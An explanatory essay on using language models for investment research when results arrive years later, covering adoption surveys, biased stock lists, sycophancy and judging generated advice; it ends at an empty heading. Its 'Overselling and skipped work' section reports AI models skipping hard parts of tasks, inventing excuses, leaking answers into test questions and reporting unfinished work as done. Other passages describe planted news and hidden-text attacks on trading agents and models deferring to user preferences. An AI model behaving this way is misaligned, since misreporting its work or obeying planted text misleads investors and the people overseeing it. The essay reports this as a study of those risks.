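# Using language models for investment research when results take years to appear

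## What is being delegated and why the answer comes late

Investment research is the work an investor does before putting money into a company: finding candidates, reading their accounts, comparing them with rivals, estimating what they are worth and choosing between them. Large investors employ analysts to do this, while private investors do it themselves or skip it. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many people in both groups have handed parts of the work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to requests.

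The model produces an answer within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether the answer was good. By then the investor has usually made a *commitment*, which is money or time that they put into a choice and cannot easily recover. Results that arrive long after the decision they would have informed are called *delayed feedback*.

### The parts of the work

Professional reports on publicly traded companies follow a fairly standard format, which AI systems now reproduce. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, describes how OpenAI's Deep Research, a program that searches the web and writes long reports, divides the work. The numerical part covers past accounts, forecasts of future accounts and a valuation. The rest is judgement about what keeps competitors out, what could go wrong and how the managers spend the company's cash. The program repeatedly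 plans, searches, reads, extracts information, writes and checks, and the finished report usually includes a recommendation.

Most requests are for less than that. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists the ordinary ones: summarising financial results and earnings calls, comparing a company's latest disclosures with earlier ones, comparing similar companies, drafting a first research note, and preparing questions for management meetings.

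Users delegate more of the decision in some of these tasks than in others. Someone who asks for a summary of a filing (a document that a company must publish, such as its annual accounts) still has to decide what to do, and can check the summary against the original. Someone who asks for a ranking has delegated most of the choice. Asking for candidates goes further in one respect, because the user never sees the companies that the model left out. The result is a *generated list*, a set of companies that a language model names as promising, with its reasons.

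### Three kinds of user

Jeremy Leung analysed companies for the Swiss bank UBS for almost two decades, then lost his job and with it his access to expensive market data. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times in September 2025, he now uses ChatGPT to choose shares for his own portfolio. He tells it to argue the case for betting against a share and to rely on credible sources, such as filings with the US regulator. He warns that it can miss analysis behind a paywall. Unlike most private investors, Leung knows what a complete analysis would contain, so he is more likely than a beginner to notice a gap.

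Some teams at Citadel, a large American hedge fund, have built AI versions of themselves that carry out research independently, as Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported in October 2026. But the firm encourages the teams that study individual companies to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings. It does not want the model to form the investment thesis (the argument for buying) on its own.

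An early-stage fund buys stakes in young private companies and may receive more applications than its staff can read properly. In *Generative AI powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues had a language model sort a database of 61,814 early-stage ventures into groups. It worked 537 times faster than a human analyst. On a score for how clearly each venture belongs to its own group rather than a neighbouring one, where 1 is the best possible, the model reached 0.35 and the analyst 0.37. On another measure, of how compact and well separated the groups are, the model did 70% better. This is a real help to a fund with many unread applications, but both scores measure how tidy the groups are, and a tidy grouping can be useless for predicting which ventures will succeed.

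### How many people do this

Published figures for private investors' use of AI for investing range from 14% to 75%. The highest comes from SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), which covered 1,000 American adults. It found that three in four investors turn to AI with investing questions, and that 86% of those users have made an investing decision based on what it told them. Investing.com's *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026) surveyed 938 Americans drawn from the site's own users. It found that 62% had used AI to help with an investment decision, including 11% who had tried it only once or twice. Both companies sell investing services, and Investing.com's paid products include AI stock-picking tools.

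In June 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans. Among the 854 who invest without a current financial adviser, 14% used AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies. The share was 25% among Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 4% among baby boomers.

The gap is due partly to the samples but more to the wording of the questions, since more people have used AI for information about investing than use it to choose investments. *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey of 836 British investors by Opinium and the Investment Association, the trade body of UK fund managers, found that 54% had used AI for investing information, while 11% had used it to generate ideas on what to invest in. *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025), a survey of 11,000 investors in 13 countries by the broker eToro, found that 19% used AI tools to pick or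 alter investments in August 2025, up from 13% a year before. The Reuters report on Leung gives eToro's figure as 13%, which matches the older survey. Together, the surveys suggest that roughly a tenth to a third of investors ask a model what to buy, which is the use that matters most here. Investing.com's 34% is the highest figure.

Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 private investors, about half recruited through an online survey platform and half through Public, a broker with its own chatbot. Of these, 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform a decision, though 41% of those users did so rarely. The researchers caution that people in both samples are probably more comfortable with technology than investors in general.

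Nearly all professional investors seem to use AI for something, but far fewer seem to have built it into how they invest. In *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* (2025), by AIMA, the trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, 95% of 150 fund managers used generative AI in their work, which can include drafting emails. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026, and 55% had built AI of some kind into at least one investment process, according to Corporate Adviser's *AI more integrated than ever into asset management investment approach*. Morningstar, which sells fund ratings and research, searched its own analysts' notes on roughly 3,200 investment strategies a year, and its *AI in Active Fund Management* (2026) reports meaningful adoption at fewer than 20 firms. Morningstar's outside assessment deserves more weight because managers describing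 themselves have a reason to sound modern, although an analyst's note could easily omit a tool that the manager uses quietly.

Visible (2026), which sells software to venture firms, found that 57% of them used AI regularly or as a core part of operations. Only 27% named deal sourcing, the search for companies to back, as one of the areas where AI had affected them most, and 30% named investment decisions.

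Few of these firms can tell whether the tools improve their returns. In an asset-manager survey covered in Wealth Professional's *Most asset managers are using AI*, 69% of respondents reported better efficiency and 8% reported better returns. *EFAMA survey* (Knab, 2026) reports that 64% of 125 asset managers surveyed by the European fund industry's trade body run live AI systems and 21.5% measure the return on their AI spending. The 8% is hard to interpret because the tools may do nothing for returns, or their effect may not have had time to show.

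All these figures are self-reported, and *Generative AI and Asset Management* notes that little observable data exists on investors' actual use. One group of researchers instead looked at trading during the hours when ChatGPT was down. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), share trading fell significantly during outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news and for those whose owners include many fast-trading institutions. This suggests that some investors relied on ChatGPT to trade.

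### What people ask

The largest body of evidence on what people ask language models about stocks comes from China. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million stock-related queries that users typed into one of the country's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. The researchers sorted the queries by task, and one query could count under several. Li's *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* reports that 77.6% of the queries asked the model to connect and interpret information, for instance to explain why something happened, judge its impact or compare companies. Users sought particular information in 44.5% of queries, asked broad questions about companies or the market in 38.8%, and asked for a summary in only 3.3%.

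That last figure is striking because users can check a summary against its source more easily than they can check any other output. Li suggests that users may not know how to ask for a summary or may not trust one. Either way, most of these investors wanted the model's judgement.

Users typically start broadly, by asking for stock recommendations or about market conditions, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. Those who continue move towards accounts, competitors and the effects of news. But 40% asked a single question and never came back, and only 8.5% asked more than 20, so the opening question was probably all the research many users did with the tool.

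Ecker and colleagues found that users more often continued after concise answers and after answers whose trading signal pointed the right way. They were less likely to continue after answers that were long or full of references. So users rewarded the model for correctly predicting short-run price moves, the feedback they could get before long-term results arrived, and were put off by references that would have let them check its reasoning. Li adds that the data can't be used to tell whether anyone became a better investor.

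American users also often ask for interpretation. In the 40,000 questions to Public's chatbot that Blankespoor and colleagues examined, users most often sought an explanation, such as how healthy a company's profit margins are, but they also frequently asked it to screen for shares that met certain criteria. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied an assistant on a US wealth management platform and found that users asked about retirement, taxes and the balance of a whole portfolio as well as particular securities.

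### How long the answer takes

Even a quick result, such as a company's share price next month, is a poor test of an investor's skill. News about the whole market can swamp anything specific to the company in a single month, and it takes many such results to learn much.

The reason for buying a share is often about the business, not its price. Suppose a model recommends a manufacturer because its new factory should raise profits. The factory has to open, win enough orders and appear in several years of accounts before anyone can tell whether that reason was right. The share price may rise in the meantime for an unrelated reason, leaving the investor with a profit but no evidence about the analysis.

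Investments in start-ups take the longest to show a result. Start-up shares have no daily market price, and the result comes when another company buys the firm, when it lists on a stock exchange or when it closes. The *Q1 2026 PitchBook NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) shows that North American venture funds started over the past decade have, at the median, still paid investors less than they put in. Many of those funds hold companies that may yet sell for a great deal, so their investors still don't know the result of decisions that some of them made almost ten years ago.

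Delay does less harm when the investor can change course. The owner of shares in a large listed company can sell them in seconds at a small cost. Selling does not undo a loss, but it lets the investor act on new information. A stake in a start-up is harder to sell, because there may be no buyer, the other shareholders may have to consent, and any buyer will often demand a steep discount. The investor can therefore do little about bad news that arrives over the years. Turning a company down can be just as final, since the funding round closes and the next one will be more expensive if the company does well.

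### An invented fund and its list

In a hypothetical example, a small fund has £1 million to split equally among ten young private companies. It asks a language model for promising ones and receives 20 names with reasons. One company makes leak detectors for water pipes. The model describes it in a few sentences, and the fund can find out whether some of them are true much sooner than others.

| Statement in the entry | When the fund can check it | How |
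|---|---|---|
| The company dates from 2023 and has 14 employees | Today | Company register, payroll records |
| A regional water utility already pays for the product | Today | The contract, a call to the utility |
| No rival sells a comparable detector | Today, with effort | A search of products and patents |
| Revenue will double by next spring | Within months | The company's accounts |
| A second utility will sign after its trial | Within months | The outcome of the trial |
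| The company will lead its market | Only at the end | Market shares years from now |
| The stake will be worth ten times its price | Only at the end | A sale, a listing or a closure |

Some sentences mix these types. "The founders have sold a company before, so this one is likely to succeed" combines a fact the fund can check today with a prediction that can't be checked yet. Phrases such as "an outstanding team" don't fit anywhere in the table until someone decides what would make them wrong.

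The fund is paying to find out which ten companies will be worth more, but it has to decide while it can check only the facts in each entry. Those facts are still worth verifying, because an entry that includes a false contract shouldn't be trusted. Even if all 20 entries are accurate in every detail, though, the ranking could be no better than a random one.

### What would count as a good list

To tell whether a model's list beats random selection, the fund needs to know how often randomly chosen companies would succeed. The *base rate* is the share of all comparable companies that succeed. Suppose it is 10%. Twenty companies chosen at random would then include two successes on average. *Precision* is the share of the model's picks that succeed. If four of its 20 picks succeed, precision is 20%, twice the base rate.

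Both numbers depend on what "success" and "comparable" mean, so the fund should define those terms before it sees any results. Far more companies survive five years than return ten times an early investor's money, so a precision of 60% could be excellent if success means a tenfold return but poor if it means survival. Precision also counts every success equally, though one very large sale can earn a fund more than several modest ones.

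With listed shares, the equivalent trap is a rising market. *Market exposure* is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common style of share, which takes no skill in selection. *Alpha* is the rest. If a portfolio that moves in step with the market gains 14% in a year when the market gains 11%, its alpha is 3 percentage points.

An often-repeated success shows why the market's return needs to be subtracted. In March 2023 the comparison company Finder asked ChatGPT for a basket of high-quality shares, and it chose 38. By September 2025, The Japan Times reported, the basket had gained nearly 55%, about 19 percentage points more than the average of the ten most popular funds in the UK. The four holdings named in the report, Nvidia, Amazon, Procter & Gamble and Walmart, are all American. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, gained 23% in 2024 and 13%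 in 2025 up to that point, according to the same report. That compounds to about 39% in dollars, before counting the last nine months of 2023. Much of the 55% may therefore come from market exposure, and a comparison with popular UK funds cannot separate that from alpha.

The invented fund cannot run even this rough calculation on its own holdings, because private companies have no daily price to compare with an index. It can compare precision with the base rate only after enough of the 20 companies have been sold, gone public or closed.

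## How a generated list of companies goes wrong

Before its results arrive, the invented fund can catch some faults in the list by reading it. Other faults produce a list that reads just like a good one, and the fund will find them only if it asks the question again in another form or checks the original documents.

### Companies that never reach the list

A reader can't tell from the list alone that the selection is skewed, because it leaves out the companies that the model passed over. The skew researchers have measured most often is towards companies that people already write about a lot.

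*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 16,200 investment requests, repeating each one five times. The requests varied in budget, time horizon, risk appetite and market conditions. The paper measured how concentrated the answers were with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product receives the same amount of money and close to 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. For stocks, the index averaged 0.95. Microsoft was among the top three stocks for every model, and Apple was in the top two for six of the seven. GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its answers about stocks, and Qwen-Plus put 32% of its stock money into Apple.

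A sensible set of large shares would often include those two companies. But a fund tracking the S&P 500 held only about 7% in Apple at the time, so 32% is hard to justify by size. The researchers told the models to give stock codes without explanation, so these figures describe quick picks, and a model that searches and writes a full report may spread its choices more widely. Asking for fairness in the prompt didn't reliably help. Four wordings lowered the index by an average of 0.02, although one cut it by 0.13 for one model and 0.17 for another.

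Models seem to favor better-known companies even when the news about them is equally good. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave 36 statements about two companies to nine models and about 100 people. Two thirds of the statements about each company were positive, but one company had 24 statements and the other had 12. People chose to invest in the company with fewer statements 40% of the time, and the models did so 31% of the time on average. The models varied a lot. GPT-5 chose it 9% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 43% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split, and Google's small Gemma 2 model preferred it.

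Choosing the better-documented company may be reasonable, since 24 reports are firmer evidence than 12. Mai and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the company with the longer record had slightly worse results, with 64% good news against 67%. Three of the four models they tried still tended to choose that company.

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how models respond when the evidence contradicts their leaning. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent arguments for buying and selling each of 427 S&P 500 companies, with every argument predicting a 5% price move. They then gave six other models equal numbers of buy and sell arguments and asked each model for a decision ten times per company. They scored each model's answers about a company from 0, for five buys and five sells, to 1, for ten identical answers. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 on the largest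 quarter of the companies and 0.67 on the smallest, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40. Differences between size groups were statistically significant for four of the six models.

Lee and colleagues' score shows that the models were more one-sided about large companies, but it ignores whether they leaned for or against them. It therefore doesn't establish the preference for large companies that Lee and colleagues infer.

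They then gave each model evidence that mostly or entirely opposed its leaning. When all the evidence opposed it, the models reversed their decision almost every time. When some of the evidence supported it, they reversed much less often. A fund that pastes in two favourable facts and three unfavourable ones may therefore get the same answer it would have got without them. The researchers caution that their design suits reasoning models poorly, because a model that works through a problem before answering can add up the percentages. The result may not hold for current models, most of which work this way.

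Start-ups are far more obscure than companies in the S&P 500, and an experiment on shopping advice suggests how that could count against them. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), researchers gave three models sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. The models never recommended an invented brand. This doesn't prove bad judgement, since a person might also distrust a face cream that nobody has heard of. But a fund that wants to find young companies before other investors do is looking for those least likely to appear in a model's training data.

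### Reasons that fit together too well

Suppose the entry for the leak-detector company says that the regulator tightened its leakage targets in January, that a utility bought the detectors in March, and that demand is therefore rising. The fund checks both dates and finds them correct. But the utility may have bought the detectors because its old supplier closed, and one purchase doesn't show that demand is rising. The fund won't find a document that contradicts the entry, because the mistake is in the inference drawn from the two events.

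Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, call it *narrative bias* when a model produces a coherent causal explanation that the available evidence doesn't justify. Their example is an earnings-call summary that presents a clean growth story and omits the warning signs scattered through the call. They attribute narrative bias to training on next-word prediction, which rewards text that flows and does nothing to preserve conflicting signals.

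Mai and colleagues tested how readily models connect events. In one scenario, a surge of emails came before a decision about a promotion, and models and people rated how strongly the two were linked, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. When the researchers changed the order of events so that a link made little sense, the ratings of the four models they retested fell to about 2.6, and direct proof of a link raised them to between 6.6 and 7. But GPT-5.2 rated the link in the original, ambiguous case at 6.2, almost as high as the 7.0 it gave the proven one, and most evidence about a young company is ambiguous.

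A model may also select evidence that fits a decision it already leans towards. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied five models that anyone can download and alter. In each, they found a single internal value that moves the model towards buying or selling, and they adjusted it while keeping the evidence the same. This changed both the models' decisions and the facts they stressed in their written reasoning. When a model could search for information, the adjustment also changed what it searched for and which evidence it selected. Two of the models leaned markedly towards buying before any adjustment, and setting the value to neutral changed about three in ten of their decisions. These models are fairly small, but the results are a good reason not to treat a long list of supporting facts as proof that a model weighed both sides.

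Other bad reasons are easier to spot. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. It repeatedly found financial misconceptions, errors carried over from earlier steps, and outdated or invented information. A reader who knows some accounting can catch a misused ratio, and anyone can look up an old figure. The paper also found that the models forecast better when they worked from official filings, and could beat the market when people guided and supervised them.

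### Agreement with whoever is asking

Few investors ask a language model a neutral question. Founders write the slides in a pitch deck to promote their company to investors, and the partner who uploads the deck may add that she likes the team.

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Writer, measured how far such hints shift a model's answers to factual questions about company filings. Telling a model that its answer was wrong usually lowered its accuracy only a little, but information about the user lowered it much more. When the prompt included a user preference that conflicted with the correct answer, GPT-5.2 fell from 87% correct to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 83% to 24%. In about three quarters of its wrong answers, GPT-5.2 didn't acknowledge that the preference had influenced it. When the preference came from a memory tool,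 like those that let chatbots recall earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 was 79% accurate, but it left the preference unacknowledged in 90% of its errors.

The researchers wrote those preferences to conflict with the answers, so ordinary remarks probably do less harm. But their questions had correct answers that someone could look up. If a partner's enthusiasm biases a judgement about which company will lead its market in eight years, the fund has no known answer to check that judgement against.

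Other people's opinions in the uploaded material can sway a model in a similar way. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models analysts' reports on companies, with and without the analysts' ratings. With the ratings, nearly all the models were about as accurate as the analysts, who were right only a third of the time. Their accuracy dropped without the ratings. The models also followed fake ratings in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model.

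An investor's enthusiasm doesn't always sway a model, though. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, ran 3,360 conversations in which seven models advised on twelve investments, from index funds to outright frauds. In half of them, the investor sounded keen at the start. The models warned keen investors about the frauds slightly more strongly than neutral ones, and none endorsed a fraud in its first answer. Lay people in the same advisory role endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds. When the investor pushed back, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened sharply, while Claude's and Gemini's became a little stronger. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may explain the resistance. If so, a fund can expect models to give it some protection against fraud, but much less against honest, mediocre start-ups with good pitch decks.

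A model can also fit its answer to one thing the client has said and neglect everything else. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models divide money among 20 investment products for 1,000 invented clients, who differed in traits such as age, income, savings, time horizon and stated risk tolerance. The researchers then fitted simple statistical models to see which traits best predicted each portfolio. For most of the OpenAI models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight and income carried very little. GPT-5.4, the newest full-size model of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Web search reduced the dependence on a single trait for some kinds of product, but it also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more alike across clients.

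Ross and Lo object that suitable advice can't depend almost entirely on one answer in a questionnaire. They don't claim that any single portfolio was wrong, since competent advisers would disagree about the right one. An individual client is unlikely to notice the problem, because her income may appear in the model's explanation even if it didn't affect the portfolio. To check, she would have to submit the same details with a different income and compare the results. A fund that tells the model it is adventurous but must return its investors' cash in four years could likewise get a list of investments that take ten years to pay off.

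### Overselling and skipped work

Finding 20 promising start-ups properly could mean reading the websites and accounts of several hundred. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that models often do only part of a large job like this and report it as finished. He calls systems "misaligned" when they don't really try to do what they are supposed to do.

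Greenblatt describes models that left out the difficult parts of a task, played down problems and stopped early with poor excuses, such as a time limit that didn't exist. They almost never reported, unprompted, that they might have done something badly. In one case he asked a model to build a set of test questions, and it wrote part of the solution into the questions. It presented examples neatly when he asked to see some, without mentioning the flaw, but identified it at once when he asked whether there were any issues. The model would also usually disclose unfinished work if he asked directly. A second model that he used as a reviewer caught many of these faults, but the first model's write-up sometimes misled it.

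He doesn't think the models were pursuing a hidden plan. He compares the behaviour to motivated reasoning and suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training.

Greenblatt bases his account mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and partly on other people's impressions. He says his use brings out the problem because he gives the models very hard tasks that run for a long time without supervision. His examples come from software and AI research, not investing, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, a long search for start-ups resembles the tasks he describes, because it is large and loosely specified, and its results are hard to check.

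It is hard to tell from a finished list whether the model skipped some of the work. If it opened the accounts of 12 companies and guessed at the other eight, it can still produce 20 entries of the same length and format. Entries that contain no figures, or that would fit any company in the industry, may be guesses.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced on work like his within a year, by April 2027, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts disagree and judging an answer is hardly easier than producing one. Picking companies years before the results arrive fits that description.

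### Why training may reward a convincing report

Greenblatt expects the main cause to be how developers grade this kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. If the task is to write a program, the grader can run it and see whether it works. A report on start-ups can't be tested this way for years, so the grader, which may be a person or another model, has to score it on how complete, specific and confident it looks.

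Suppose a grader scores two reports on the same 20 companies. One includes a note that the model found no accounts for six of them, while the other fills those six entries with general remarks. Unless the grader opens the sources, the second report will seem more thorough and get the higher score. Over thousands of such tasks, the model learns to hide its gaps and avoid the parts of a job where failure would be obvious, and it then does the same when working for customers.

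Kong and colleagues describe a closely related problem they call *objective bias*. Training tends to reward a confident, specific answer more than an admission of ignorance, so a model may firmly recommend buying a stock on weak evidence. This makes Greenblatt's explanation more plausible, but it is not direct evidence of how any developer grades investment reports. Users' reactions could push models the same way. The Chinese investors described earlier were less likely to continue after answers full of references, so a developer who trained on that behaviour would teach the model to leave references out.

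One reply is that developers can still use results that arrive late. They already receive some delayed information, such as complaints weeks after an answer, and they could collect more by having the model ask the user six months later what happened. They could then reward the reports that held up.

That should work for the parts of the fund's list that resolve within months, such as the leak-detector company's revenue or the second utility's decision. It is much less promising for choosing companies, because a sale or closure may come eight years later, after the developer has replaced the model. One company's fate also depends so much on luck that training on it would often reward bad reasoning. Developers could instead give a model documents from 2015 and score it on what followed, but the scores would suffer from look-ahead bias if the model already knew the outcomes. Models may therefore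 become good at forecasting next year's revenue well before they become good at choosing companies.

### When several models agree

A cautious fund might ask three models for a list and keep the names that appear on all three. This is a sound method if the models make unrelated mistakes. When three models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single model.

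Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, tested this on daily buy and sell calls that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made on 24 large US-listed shares, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. On 189 occasions all three made a call on the same share on the same day. In calm markets 97.0% of these were unanimous buys, and after a fall in the market 95.6% were. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent voters:

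3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

The majority of the three models was right about the share's direction over roughly the next month 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. Three independent models of the same accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time by majority vote.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models agree in general. Zhang didn't count "hold" as a call, so when one model said "hold" and the other two agreed on a call, it was left out of the comparison when it could have counted as disagreeing. Nearly all the remaining calls were buys, and models that make the same call on a share are right or wrong together, so their errors match. The ledger also covers few companies and less than a year. The unanimous buys did have some value. In calm markets, 61.9% of them came before a rise, compared with a base rate of 53.2% for all the shares. But that gap includes the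 effect of market exposure, and these shares tended to move more than the market.

Different models produce different lists. Zhi and colleagues found that the overlap between any two models' sets of recommended stocks was at most 0.39, where 1 would mean identical sets. The models had the famous names in common. If three of them pick Microsoft, the fund has learned little, because all three would probably have picked it anyway.

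Asking one model repeatedly gives even weaker confirmation. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the arguments for and against each company were evenly balanced, yet on average about 93% of DeepSeek-V3's answers about each of the largest companies went the same way (a score of 0.86). Nine identical answers out of ten can therefore result from the model's bias rather than from strong evidence about the company.

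### Pages written for chatbots to find

Two models may both name an obscure maker of leak detectors because they found it on the same web page, so their agreement isn't necessarily more informative than agreement on Microsoft.

A chatbot that searches the web builds its answer partly from the pages it finds, and anyone can publish a page. A promoter can write rankings, reviews and comparisons that name a company as a leader in its field, and spread them over several sites so that they look like separate opinions. This would hardly matter for Apple, because so many other people write about it, but the promoter's pages could be most of what the chatbot finds about a start-up with 14 employees. The shortage of material that keeps honest unknown companies off a list also makes it easy for a promoter to get an unknown company included.

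Laboratory tests suggest that planted text can influence financial decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on AI systems that trade shares. In one, researchers generated fake financial news and refined it according to how the trading system reacted. They found that 69% of the fake items reached the system's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In another, researchers altered headlines on a single day with hidden text and lookalike letters, which reduced the annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. These were deliberate attacks on trading systems, so an investor can't use the rates to estimate how often promoters succeed with an ordinary chatbot.

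Anyone who follows the links can spot clumsy promotion. Several cited articles may share the same phrases, or the company may own the site that published the "independent" ranking. Hidden text is harder to catch because the model reads it, while a person who opens the page sees only an ordinary article.

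## How people judge and act on the analysis

A faulty analysis does no harm if the reader notices the fault and ignores the recommendation. In experiments, people have mostly been bad at noticing such faults, and talking with a model has often made them more confident. Yet the best evidence from real accounts shows that investors make better purchases after they start using an assistant. Much of the difference between these findings comes from what people ask the model to do.

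### A forecast of Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders describe an experiment with nearly 300 executives and managers. They showed the participants recent share prices of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed Nvidia with their peers.

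The ChatGPT users became significantly more optimistic and confident, and they made worse forecasts than the people who had talked to each other. Discussion had made that second group more cautious. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made people feel very sure of their forecasts, and that they had no sceptical colleague to challenge them.

The accuracy result is limited evidence because it covers one share over one month. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. Part of the gap may also be because colleagues improved the forecasts, rather than because ChatGPT made them worse. Participants used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a current one.

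The rise in confidence doesn't depend on what Nvidia's price did afterwards, and other researchers have found something similar. Powell's *Cognitive surrender* reports Wharton School research in which using AI raised people's confidence by nearly 12 percentage points, even when the AI was wrong about half the time. Managers of a fund that won't know its results for years have to rely partly on how confident they feel, and using a model may make them more confident whether or not the model is right.

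*The Double-Edged Mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 374 people whose pay depended on their investment decisions. Some had a search engine, some a chatbot, and some no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested. That confidence may well benefit people who would otherwise leave all their savings in cash. But participants could also get the chatbot to confirm what they already wanted to believe, even though the chatbot wasn't biased.

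### Whether people recognise worse advice

A personal adviser has to find out what a client wants and then explain which investments fit. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell when a model does this badly.

The researchers gave each participant a short story about an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends, and asked the participant to play that person. A model interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies, one at a time. The participant then ranked the companies, and the researchers compared this ranking with a financial expert's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

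In one part of the study, each participant tried an adviser that used the interview and one that didn't. The average score was 0.11 without the interview and 0.31 with it. But with the interview, participants averaged 0.48 when it had captured more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't, which means that in the second case they tended to rank unsuitable companies above suitable ones. The model may not be the only cause of these poor rankings, since some participants confused basic terms, such as growth shares and value shares, and might have ranked the companies badly with any adviser.

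Participants barely noticed the difference between the two advisers. They rated both 5.69 out of 7 for competence on average. Ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only one of seven questions about the adviser, which asked whether it provided the financial knowledge participants needed. The personalised version scored higher on that question.

In another part of the study, both advisers interviewed participants but had different personalities. One was extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other was conscientious, reserved and more anxious. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89), but they ranked the companies less well after talking to it (0.12 against 0.26). Those whose interviews had gone well with both advisers also had more emotional trust in the extroverted one.

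Only 31 participants ranked four companies each, so the gap in ranking could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that a friendlier personality made people keener to use the adviser, with no sign that it improved their choices.

The participants came from a university, and the researchers used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model far weaker than today's leading ones. A stronger model would probably conduct better interviews, but its remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot. These participants missed mistakes on a question that an expert could settle the same day.

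### Style, labels and disclosure

People who can't judge the substance of advice may go by how it sounds or who seems to have written it. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested the effects of style and source label separately. For each of eight personal-finance decisions, they prepared advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some participants saw the correct source label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none. The 285 participants, all American adults, each rated four pieces of advice.

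The style of the advice had a broader influence than labels identifying who wrote it. Style affected what participants thought of the message and how much they worried that following it would be unsafe. An expert label did make the source seem more knowledgeable. Participants liked the planner's style best even when the advice had no label.

In the same study, style, label and type of decision together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in people's ratings of the advice's quality, their trust in it and their willingness to follow it. Adding people's impressions of the advice to the analysis raised the share explained to 76% for trust and 83% for willingness to follow. People who rated the advice highly tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to say they would follow it.

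That sequence is plausible, but the ratings can't prove it. The same people answered all the questions in one sitting, and anyone who generally liked a piece of advice would probably have scored it highly throughout. Participants also didn't risk any money on their answers. The evidence for the effect of style is stronger, because the researchers assigned the styles at random. This effect is also the finding that should worry an investor most, since a model can write like a professional planner without the planner's training or legal duties.

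Telling people about a conflict of interest may not protect them either. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome, so nobody had to predict the market to choose correctly. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference.

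### What investors bought after asking

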